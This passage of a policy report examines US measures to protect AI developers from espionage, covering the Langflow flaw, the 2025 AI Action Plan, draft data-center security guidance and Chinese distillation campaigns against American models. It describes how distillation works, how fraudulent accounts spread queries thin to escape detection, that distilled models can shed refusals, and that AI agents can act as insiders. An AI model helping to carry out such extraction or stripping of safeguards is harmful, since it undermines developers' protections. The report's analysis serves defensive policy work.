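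Attackers were using the flaw by January 23, 2026, according to *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* by the security company CrowdSec. CrowdSec could not measure the scale of the attacks because the internet addresses it saw belonged to victims. In March, researchers reported that a hacking group called MuddyWater had used the flaw to get into its targets' networks (The Hacker News, 2026). In CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against Global Government and Commercial Networks*, American and British agencies had already linked MuddyWater to the Iranian government and to cyber espionage.

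CISA keeps a public catalog of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal civilian agencies must deal with each one by a set date. CISA added the Langflow flaw on May 21, 2026, and gave agencies until June 4 to follow the maker's instructions for fixing it, or to stop using the program if no fix was available, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-34291 Detail*.

An agency that waited for the listing would have been exposed for almost four months after the first known attacks. CISA's catalog is older than both orders, so CISA might well have listed Langflow without them. Still, the case supports using existing processes, because the flaw was in ordinary web software and had an ordinary fix. CISA listed another Langflow flaw in August 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

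This process works less well for flaws in a model itself. If a user can talk a chatbot into revealing private data, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining may only reduce the problem. An agency then has no obvious point at which to mark the flaw as fixed.

### What reaches a frontier developer

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer had stored a key to the company's training data in Langflow. The company could have learned from CISA's public entry that attackers were exploiting the flaw. The entry did not name the attackers or their targets, and the June 4 deadline did not apply to the company.

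On June 10, CISA (2026) issued new patching rules that direct agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lower-risk ones later. The rules apply to civilian agencies' systems and not to contractors, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The executive order that Trump signed that month also directed agencies to prioritize defending government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

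Indicators of compromise could help a developer more directly. If the Defense Department traced an attack on one of its AI systems to a particular server, a developer could search its own logs for that server's address. But Order 14144 does not require agencies to share these indicators with companies. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how AI developers and the government could voluntarily exchange information about incidents.

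CISA also had an automated system for exchanging indicators, but its future was uncertain. In September 2025, the DHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CISA decide whether to keep the system running after the end of that month. Friedman (2025) reported in *DHS inspector general raises concerns over CISA indicator sharing program* that the law authorizing the system was due to lapse on October 1. That was a month before the deadline for sharing indicators about AI systems.

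### The secure software rules for suppliers

Biden planned much stricter rules for government suppliers, including AI developers that sell to the government. A 2021 order had limited agencies to software whose producers had signed a statement attesting that they followed secure development practices. Biden conceded in Order 14144 that some suppliers made this commitment but didn't fix well-known flaws.

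The January order would have had CISA check the statements. A company selling a chatbot to the Agriculture Department, for example, would have sent CISA its statement in machine-readable form, with supporting evidence and a list of its civilian agency customers. CISA would have confirmed that every statement was complete and tested a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director would have published the test results, naming the company and the software version, and could have referred failures to the Attorney General.

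Trump's June order struck all of these checks, along with a plan to make federal contractors follow minimum cybersecurity practices chosen by NIST. Cybersecurity Dive called the cuts a significant reversal, after years of major cyberattacks linked to insecure software.

Trump's June order kept NIST's guidance work but set later deadlines. NIST had to set up an industry consortium by August 1, 2025, publish advice on installing security updates by September 2, and release a draft of its revised secure development framework by December 1. The final framework was due 120 days after the draft. Biden had planned to add parts of it to the requirements for suppliers, but Trump removed that step, which made the framework optional for them.

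The older requirement for signed statements survived the June order, as Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity* pointed out, although Axios' *Trump quietly throws out Biden's cyber policies* (2025) reported that the statements were gone. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, rescinded the requirement on January 23, 2026. Many companies had taken the June cuts as a sign that this was coming, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) left each agency to set its own requirements, which may still include the old form or a list of the components in a program.

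On November 10, 2025, by contrast, the Pentagon began phasing in a requirement that contractors hold a security certification if they keep certain government information on their own systems, according to Covington (2025). A frontier developer with a defense contract might have to secure the network that holds the Pentagon's documents, but the certification would not necessarily cover the separate servers that hold the developer's model weights.

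The civilian rules were also poorly suited to preventing espionage. They were meant to protect buyers from flaws in a product, while a spy who copies model weights harms the seller. Some measures help with both problems, such as limiting access to the systems where engineers write code. A developer that took those measures to win federal customers might have made its weights harder to steal, but the rules would not have applied to a developer without federal customers.

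### The case for the cuts

In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025), the administration said that the June order refocused AI security work on finding and managing vulnerabilities "rather than censorship". The administration also accused Biden of imposing burdensome paperwork on software suppliers and micromanaging technical decisions that departments were better placed to make.

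The charge of censorship does not match the AI section of Biden's order, which covered power companies, military networks, datasets and secure software. CyberScoop suggested that the White House might have meant a report in which congressional Republicans claimed that the Biden administration had used AI to promote censorship. The White House did not respond to CyberScoop's questions.

The complaint about micromanagement is stronger. Biden's order chose research topics for four agencies whose staff probably knew more about the gaps in the field, and it provided no funding. But an agency left to choose its own topics may do nothing, and Trump did not ask the agencies to propose better topics.

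Biden had planned to make the signed forms more reliable by checking them, but Trump dropped the checks. Seven months later, Vought dropped the requirement for the forms. An agency can now ask a risky supplier harder questions than those on the standard form, if it has staff who know what to ask.

Goodin (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity takes a big hit in new Trump executive order* that security practitioners worried about weaker requirements for government software and quantum-resistant encryption. Axios found the reaction mixed, with some people reassured that work on secure software would continue. The critics quoted by Axios and CyberScoop discussed digital identity, not AI. One of them, Jeremy Grant of the Better Identity Coalition, disputed the White House's claim that Biden had ordered the government to issue digital IDs to illegal immigrants. He said the January order did not require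 the government to issue digital IDs to anyone.

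## The July 2025 AI Action Plan's promise to protect AI companies

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after the June cybersecurity order, the White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Trump's Order 14179 had called for the plan in January. Its 28 pages cover topics ranging from apprenticeships for electricians to export controls on chipmaking equipment. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counted more than 90 policy goals. A later audit, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), counted 103 recommendations.

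The plan does not itself order anyone to act. Each list of proposals is headed "Recommended Policy Actions", and hardly any of the proposals have a deadline. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, described the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the proposals were limited to tools the federal government already had.

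When the plan launched, Trump signed three executive orders to carry out some of its recommendations. They dealt with data center permits, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. None was mainly about protecting developers from spies.

### One sentence for developers

The plan's promise to AI companies is a single recommendation under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. The White House wanted the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI and "other appropriate members of the IC" (the intelligence community) to work with leading American developers to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations from security risks". Those risks include hackers, insiders "and others".

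On paper, the plan's promise went further than the public text of NSM-25, which gave no instruction specifically about insiders. The phrase "AI innovations" is also broad enough to include training methods and chip designs, so it would cover most of what Linwei Ding stole from Google.

The recommendation does not mention foreign governments, though "malicious cyber actors" can include them. It also does not name the FBI, which would normally investigate an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The FBI could join as one of the "other" intelligence agencies, but the sentence gives it no specific role. The term "leading" developers could exclude a startup that writes training software for several of them, though its code might interest a spy as much as theirs.

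"Enable" is the hardest word to interpret. DHS could email every developer a checklist on insider threats and claim to have enabled them to protect themselves. The FBI could also brief a company's security staff every month on how foreign services approach AI engineers. Both would fit the recommendation, but the briefings would be far more useful.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praised the emphasis on physical security and cybersecurity at frontier labs. Citing the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bullock argued that the labs could not yet protect their weights and algorithmic secrets from China. Bullock read the recommendation generously, since it mentions neither weights nor physical security. Bullock also wrote that the plan's value would depend on how orders and agencies carried it out.

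### What a binding instruction would have needed

An instruction that the White House can enforce needs a responsible agency, a specific product and a deadline, as well as money or at least staff who can leave other work. Biden's supply-chain task in NSM-25 met the first three requirements because ODNI had to produce a list of critical nodes within 180 days. The Action Plan's recommendation has three named leaders and an unspecified number of others, but no product, deadline or money, so if nothing happens, each agency can reasonably say that it was waiting for another.

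A binding version of the promise might have given the FBI director 90 days to offer every frontier developer a classified briefing on foreign attempts to recruit AI staff, and then required a report to the president on which companies had accepted. Even if the report was never made public, White House staff would have known whether it arrived.

There are good reasons for the looser wording, which leaves the methods open. Agencies could already warn companies under existing law, and the government could not make a developer accept advice about its own employees. A deadline for "collaboration" can also produce a meeting that achieves little. But these reasons do not explain why the White House put three bodies in charge. CSET's public tracker of the plan's provisions lists who is responsible for each, who supports them and what type of action they should take.

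### The center for sharing AI threat information

The plan proposed an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), which DHS would lead with help from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Companies in a single industry, such as water, finance or health care, use an ISAC to warn each other about threats. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology instead of an industry.

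A fake recruiter might offer engineers at one developer well-paid consulting work abroad. That company could send the recruiter's name and messages to the center, and other developers could check whether the same person had contacted their engineers. Without a center, each company might see only one odd approach and ignore it. But developers compete for the same engineers and customers, so they may not want to reveal a security problem to each other.

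It is unclear whether the AI-ISAC would handle such a case. Its stated purpose is to share information on AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", which clearly covers a hospital whose chatbot has a security flaw. A developer worried about its own staff is a less obvious fit, because AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors the government recognizes.

IT-ISAC, the existing information-sharing center for technology companies, questioned the need for a new one in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, also said in February 2026 that the government did not want to duplicate what private groups already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). More than six months after the plan's release, the center was still the subject of a "pre-decisional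 memo", with several options and no launch date. Andersen defended the slow pace by saying that a badly designed center might lead the industry to set up "a separate, parallel group".

CNAS (2026) observed that the plan's sharing proposals also relied heavily on companies' voluntary cooperation under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law whose approaching expiry had put CISA's automated exchange of indicators in doubt. CNAS gave the example of an attack that Anthropic had discovered through its own monitoring. The government could learn of such an attack early only if the company chose to report it.

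In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary clearinghouse led by the Treasury Department. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* described it as mirroring the AI-ISAC proposal. The group, made up of AI developers and essential services, shares information about software flaws that advanced AI systems find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This could help a bank fix its software before criminals attack it, but it would do little for an AI developer whose employee was copying files for a foreign intelligence service.

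DHS had also lost the leading role the plan gave it. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reported that the White House had left CISA out of public discussions of its new AI task force. Experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed a different solution in August 2026. It wanted the government to designate AI, including frontier models' weights, as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, explained that designation would give companies access to federal incident response and threat intelligence tailored to them, often for free. Designation would settle whether developers belong in the system, but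 Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted that choosing a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war.

### Standards for high-security data centers

The plan is much more explicit about the threat when it discusses the government's own data centers. It recommends high-security military and intelligence data centers that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, were to lead the writing of new technical standards, working with industry.

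A year later, NIST organized a two-day online workshop on the subject with CAISI and a Defense Department computing program, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026). On July 27, 2026, NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, and asked for comments by September 25. The draft cites the plan's call for standards, but it is a study of threats with basic recommendations. Guo and Tomlinson described it as groundwork for later guidelines and wrote that established standards specifically for AI data center security were still lacking.

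The draft divides a data center's computing environment into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. One difference is that AI centers often serve many outside customers, which gives attackers more ways in. The threats include model theft, insiders, tampered hardware, hidden flaws in firmware (the basic software that starts and controls a machine) and distillation. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as potential insiders, because agents can act with the access people give them.

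The draft suggests limiting how quickly data can enter or leave some high-security centers. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it out in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The limit would not stop someone from taking a few pages of notes on a training method.

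Other recommendations include:

- checking every user, device and program continuously instead of trusting anything already inside the network, an approach called zero trust;
- confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while a chip processes it, so that even the center's operators cannot read it;
- logging customers' queries and the model's answers, to help detect distillation;
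- requiring a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into use.

The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and personnel to a related project. A complete standard would need to cover all of these, since a technician with a key to the server room can get around many software defenses. Even a complete data center standard might not have caught Ding, who copied text from internal documents on a company laptop.

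The draft also does not by itself bind the agencies that the recommendation it cites was meant for. The plan called for standards for military and intelligence data centers, which would generally run national security systems. By law, NIST's guidelines apply to those systems only if the officials responsible for them approve. The guidance is also voluntary for private companies, including those that hold the most advanced models.

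Government purchasing could change that. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) warned companies that agencies had turned earlier NIST publications into contract requirements. If agencies do the same with the final guidelines, a developer that sells to the government might have to secure the servers that run its models, but the rules might not cover a separate center where it trains the next one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* tests existing general security standards against that second kind of center, which has a single owner and user and exists to train frontier models.

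Two related recommendations have had some follow-up. One was to keep foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of American AI infrastructure, and Wiley noted that agencies were banning some foreign-made equipment used in data centers. The other was to give agencies more classified computing systems. According to the Wilson Center, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has since opened its first enterprise cloud authorized for certain secret nuclear data, though the agency publishes no figures on its use.

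### Private labs and the military standard

Two days after the plan's release, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, welcomed the standards for military data centers but objected that private frontier labs "also need such protections" (IST, 2025). It wrote that most of those labs were unprepared for the most capable states that might want to steal or manipulate their technology.

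The argument is strong because government data centers mostly run models that companies have already trained. If the military's copy of a model is well guarded, a foreign intelligence service can try to steal the model from its developer, where it may also find the training methods and the unfinished successor. Protecting only the government's copy would keep an adversary from reading classified queries or tampering with that system, but it would not keep the model secret.

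The military standard is difficult to apply to a company, though. A classified facility can require security clearances and keep its machines off the internet, but an AI developer employs people from many countries, sells access to millions of customers and releases new models every few months. To meet that standard, the developer would have to accept slower research or separate its most valuable work from the rest of the business, and the plan offers no money for either.

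IST had already convened an industry task force on Security Level 5, the top level of a scale for protecting AI systems. This level is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. By July 2025, the task force had written an initial standard and was working out how companies could build data centers that met it. It did not depend on the government, but it could not make anyone adopt its standard.

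IST also saw a tension in the plan between protecting American AI from theft and encouraging developers to publish models' weights for anyone to download. The two aims are compatible if the purpose is to protect property, since the plan lets developers decide whether to publish, but they conflict if the purpose is to keep powerful models away from the Chinese military, which can use a published model as easily as a stolen one. IST called for a serious discussion of the limits of openness. The R Street Institute, by contrast, praised the plan for recognizing the strategic value of open models.

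### Chinese models and foreign projects

CAISI has made the clearest progress, though its task is only indirectly related to espionage. Under the plan, it was to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It was also to work with security agencies on the risks of adversaries' AI systems, such as backdoors, and to assess those systems' capabilities. According to the Wilson Center, CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also released a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute.

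An agency can use these reports to judge whether a foreign model is safe to use and how far its makers are behind American companies, but not to determine how the makers caught up. A Chinese model might match an American one on a test because of original research, distillation, stolen methods or a mixture. The Wilson Center also found no public evidence of how agencies use the results when buying software or protecting infrastructure.

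A less noticed recommendation could provide some of the missing evidence. The plan asks intelligence agencies to work with CAISI, the Energy Department and White House offices to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. If an analyst learned that a foreign laboratory was using a technique known only inside one American company, that would be a reason to warn the company. But the intelligence would probably be classified, and the plan does not mention sharing it with developers.

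### Recruiting people who understand the technology

The plan urged agencies, including NIST, CAISI, the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, to recruit leading AI researchers. The stated purpose was to evaluate AI systems, but the researchers could also help with counterintelligence. For example, an investigator who finds a page of numbers on a suspect's laptop may need a researcher to identify them as the settings for an expensive training run.

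When the plan came out, Cybersecurity Dive doubted that agencies could do all this after the administration's staff cuts. NIST was losing AI and cybersecurity researchers, and layoffs at CISA could make it harder to run an AI-ISAC. The government launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit technical talent, but it had brought in ten employees by late May 2026, according to Defense One (2026). That figure excludes researchers whom agencies hired directly, so it is a poor measure of the whole recommendation, but it suggests a slow start.

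### Progress after a year

| Recommendation | Lead | Delivery status |
|---|---|---|
| Help developers protect their innovations | Defense Department, DHS, CAISI and other intelligence agencies | Unknown |
| Set up an AI-ISAC | DHS | Still a draft memo in February 2026; a group for sharing software flaws followed in July |
| Write standards for high-security data centers | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST | Draft threat analysis published in July 2026 |
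| Evaluate adversaries' AI models | CAISI | Delivered for several Chinese models |
| Collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Intelligence agencies, Energy Department, CAISI and White House offices | Unknown |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | No single lead | Unknown overall |

The Wilson Center judged that by August 27, 2026, the administration had completed a public product for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Work was under way on nine, and the center could not verify progress on the other 33 from public evidence. Agencies did best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, as with CAISI's evaluations, and worse where they needed money or cooperation from other agencies or companies, as with protecting developers from spies.

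The R Street Institute praised the plan in 2025 but wrote that the real challenge would be for agencies to carry it out and sustain the effort. According to *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026), the White House's approach to security had departed from the plan by July 2026, even though advances in AI had made the plan's concern with national security look prescient.

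The administration gave its main public account of the plan's progress on January 14, 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified as the only witness at a House hearing. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) said the hearing would inform future legislation. Kratsios testified that the White House was coordinating the work across the government, and he summarized the plan as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. In a June 2026 fact sheet, the White House described the plan only as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations. The same month, Trump ordered agencies in NSPM-11 to form security partnerships with private companies.

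## Distillation becomes a national security concern, 2025 to September 2026

The Action Plan promised to help developers guard against hackers and insiders. By early 2026, the leading American companies were complaining that Chinese competitors were using fraudulent accounts to put millions of questions to American models, then training their own models on the answers. This practice, called distillation, requires no break-in, so it does not fit easily under directives written to counter spies.

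### What the copier gets

Distillation starts with a set of questions that test whatever skill the copier's own model lacks. The copier sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. The copier's model, the student, then trains on the pairs of questions and answers. At each step, a training program checks how probable the student found the teacher's next token, and adjusts the student's weights to make that token more probable. In symbols, the program reduces

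loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer and p is the probability the student gives it. After enough examples, the student answers new questions much as the teacher would. If the answers include worked steps, it learns to write those out too.

A developer distilling its own model can use the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible token. Outside customers usually see only the finished text, so they learn less from each answer, but they may not need many answers. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 bilingual examples for further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's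 *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities the thief never tested, while a distiller gets only samples of the model's behavior and still needs a base model, chips and engineers to use them. The distiller also has to collect new samples from each new American model, which gives the developer repeated chances to notice.

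Most distillation is uncontroversial. Companies distill their own large models into small ones that are cheaper to run, and many developers of open models let others train on those models' answers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, though its documents do not instruct companies to distill American models, according to AsiaOne.

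The security argument is mainly about who gains the American models' abilities. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Distillation also may not carry over the original model's refusals. If the copier keeps only answers about finding software flaws, the new model gets no examples of the original declining to help.

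### From company complaints to a White House memo

The House committee on competition with China had already warned about DeepSeek in 2025. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the same committee, listed the complaints that followed. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a letter to the committee on February 12, 2026. Google published a report on distillation the same day, and Anthropic made its complaint on February 23. Anthropic named DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, and counted 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

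Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks. That averages about 27 a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might send. An AI developer that checks accounts one at a time could easily miss such a campaign.

The White House science office, OSTP, responded on April 23 with NSTM-4, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, a memorandum to the heads of departments and agencies. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. But he also wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported.

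Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memo's four commitments. The administration would:

- tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, including the tactics and the actors involved;
- help companies coordinate their defenses with one another;
- work with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping it;
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

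As quoted, none of these commitments names a responsible agency or sets a deadline, and the Action Plan's promise had the same weakness. A science adviser, not the president, signed the memo, and it imposed no sanctions. Still, its first commitment is a clearer promise to warn developers than anything in the public text of NSM-25, though it covers only distillation.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called for further measures in *AI Distillation Attacks*: specific ways to hold the copiers accountable and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

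Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate over the second commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which they had exchanged some information about distillation. But competitors that share information about their customers risk violating antitrust law. Just Security's writer expected narrow exchanges about security to survive in court, but also expected cautious company lawyers to limit them until the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they were acceptable. The two agencies had issued a similar statement about cybersecurity in 2014.

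The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about three Chinese developers and sent a formal message to Beijing. In June, Trump made helping companies counter distillation part of NSPM-11. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

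On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's new Claude Fable model to build Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

### The advisory of September 8

Seven weeks later, three agencies made a much broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) covers six companies:

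| Company | Period | American models include |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

The agencies wrote that these companies had together extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. Common targets were coding, mathematics, customer service dialogue and the ability to act as an agent. The agencies repeated the charge that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and added that it had used GPT-4o to train the earlier K2.

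They also wrote that the companies had done this "likely with Chinese government awareness". In US intelligence assessments, "likely" usually means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Saying that a government knew what its companies were doing is a weaker charge than saying it directed them, a distinction that mattered in court in the Ding case.

The dates in the entry on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models listed. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, but then the stated period is wrong. The error doesn't refute the accusation,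 but it is a reason to treat the details with care.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes under a permissive license, so training on that model's answers may not have broken any rules.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI work, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company that runs such a campaign presumably finds the answers valuable, but that doesn't show it would be far behind without them.

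The volume of distilled data does little to show how much it contributed to a model. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion tokens of distilled answers would be less than 0.1 percent of that. But most training data is ordinary text, while a small number of excellent worked solutions, used late in training, can teach a model a particular skill.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Just Security, which favors sanctions, conceded this spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one developer, and that the debate had relied on disclosures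 by the companies whose models were copied. The September advisory added the agencies' judgment but did not settle the question.

American companies have since made distillation harder. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is decent evidence that Z.AI had been relying on answers from American models. But Z.AI released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that claim is true, Z.AI's own engineering matters too.

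Chips may matter more than either. According to people familiar with the matter, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, and that losing it can delay a model. Washington's claim that distillation is the main reason for their progress remains unproven.

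China's commerce ministry rejects the claim altogether. Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry complained in July that US officials were ignoring how close together Chinese and American models were released. A short interval leaves less time for copying but does not rule it out, since a developer can add distilled answers near the end of training.

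In its reply to the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use for "mutual learning", and accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly. It pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

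The charge of double standards is only partly fair. As the ministry noted, Chinese developers offer their open models to companies around the world, including American ones. American developers say they did not permit the copying and that the copiers hid their identities. The ministry's answer, as Xinhua reported it, did not address the fraudulent accounts.

### Breach of contract or theft

The legal dispute is largely about permission, because distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without its consent. A customer who ignores such terms normally breaches the contract. The developer can close the account or sue, but it may struggle to collect damages from a company in China.

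Trade secret law protects only information that is kept secret, but developers sell their models' answers to anyone with a subscription. Copying on a large scale might still be illegal. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a robot to harvest millions of insurance quotes from a free website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer might argue the same about millions of answers, and it would have a better case if the copier had extracted reasoning that the model normally hides. The use of false identities would help show that the copier used improper means. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument for a language model. A copyright claim is less promising, because American copyright law protects only works with a human author.

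American developers' own training practices also weaken their complaint. They trained their models largely on other people's writing, taken from the open internet, and several are being sued over it, as Johnson noted. A company that calls such training lawful will have some trouble explaining why training on its own output is theft. Its best answer is that the output was obtained through fraudulent accounts.

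US officials have not always been precise about whether distillation is theft. In July, Kratsios wrote of "stealing proprietary U.S. technology". In Chengdu that month, Commerce officials warned only that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The September advisory describes unauthorized access that violated companies' terms of use.

The government can restrict exports to a company without proving theft. It can add the company to the Entity List after finding that it acts against American national security or foreign policy interests. By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A bill that a House committee approved in April would require a public list of those responsible and would authorize but not require sanctions.

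### What a company can do with the advisory

The advisory's recommendations are voluntary. The three agencies recommended that companies watch for unusual accounts and usage patterns, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the data less valuable, and share what they find with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been complaining for seven months and probably learned little about their own customers from the warning. A cloud platform or a reseller of access to several models may have learned more, since it might have known only that a customer paid on time. It now has six names to check and a good reason to refuse a sale or ask who is behind an account. If it ignores the warning, it will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know.

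The advice to alter answers carries a risk for honest customers. A hospital's software team, for example, might use a model so heavily that the developer wrongly concludes the team is copying it. The team can appeal if the developer closes its account, but if the developer secretly makes the answers worse, the team may put faulty code into use without knowing why. A developer that follows this advice needs to be very sure that the customer is copying its model.

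The advisory fulfills the April memo's promise to share information about tactics and actors. It came four and a half months after the memo and is public, so the six Chinese companies can read it too. It does not remove the antitrust risk of sharing information with competitors, which only the antitrust agencies or Congress can reduce. The memo also promised best practices, and in October members of both parties were still proposing that NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

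## The two directives of June 2026

About six weeks after the White House science office's memo on distillation, Trump signed two directives that touch on protecting AI companies. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, deals mainly with the danger that advanced models will help hackers. NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 5, is mainly about getting the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. These were the main tasks with deadlines:

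| Due in 2026 | Task | Responsible | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
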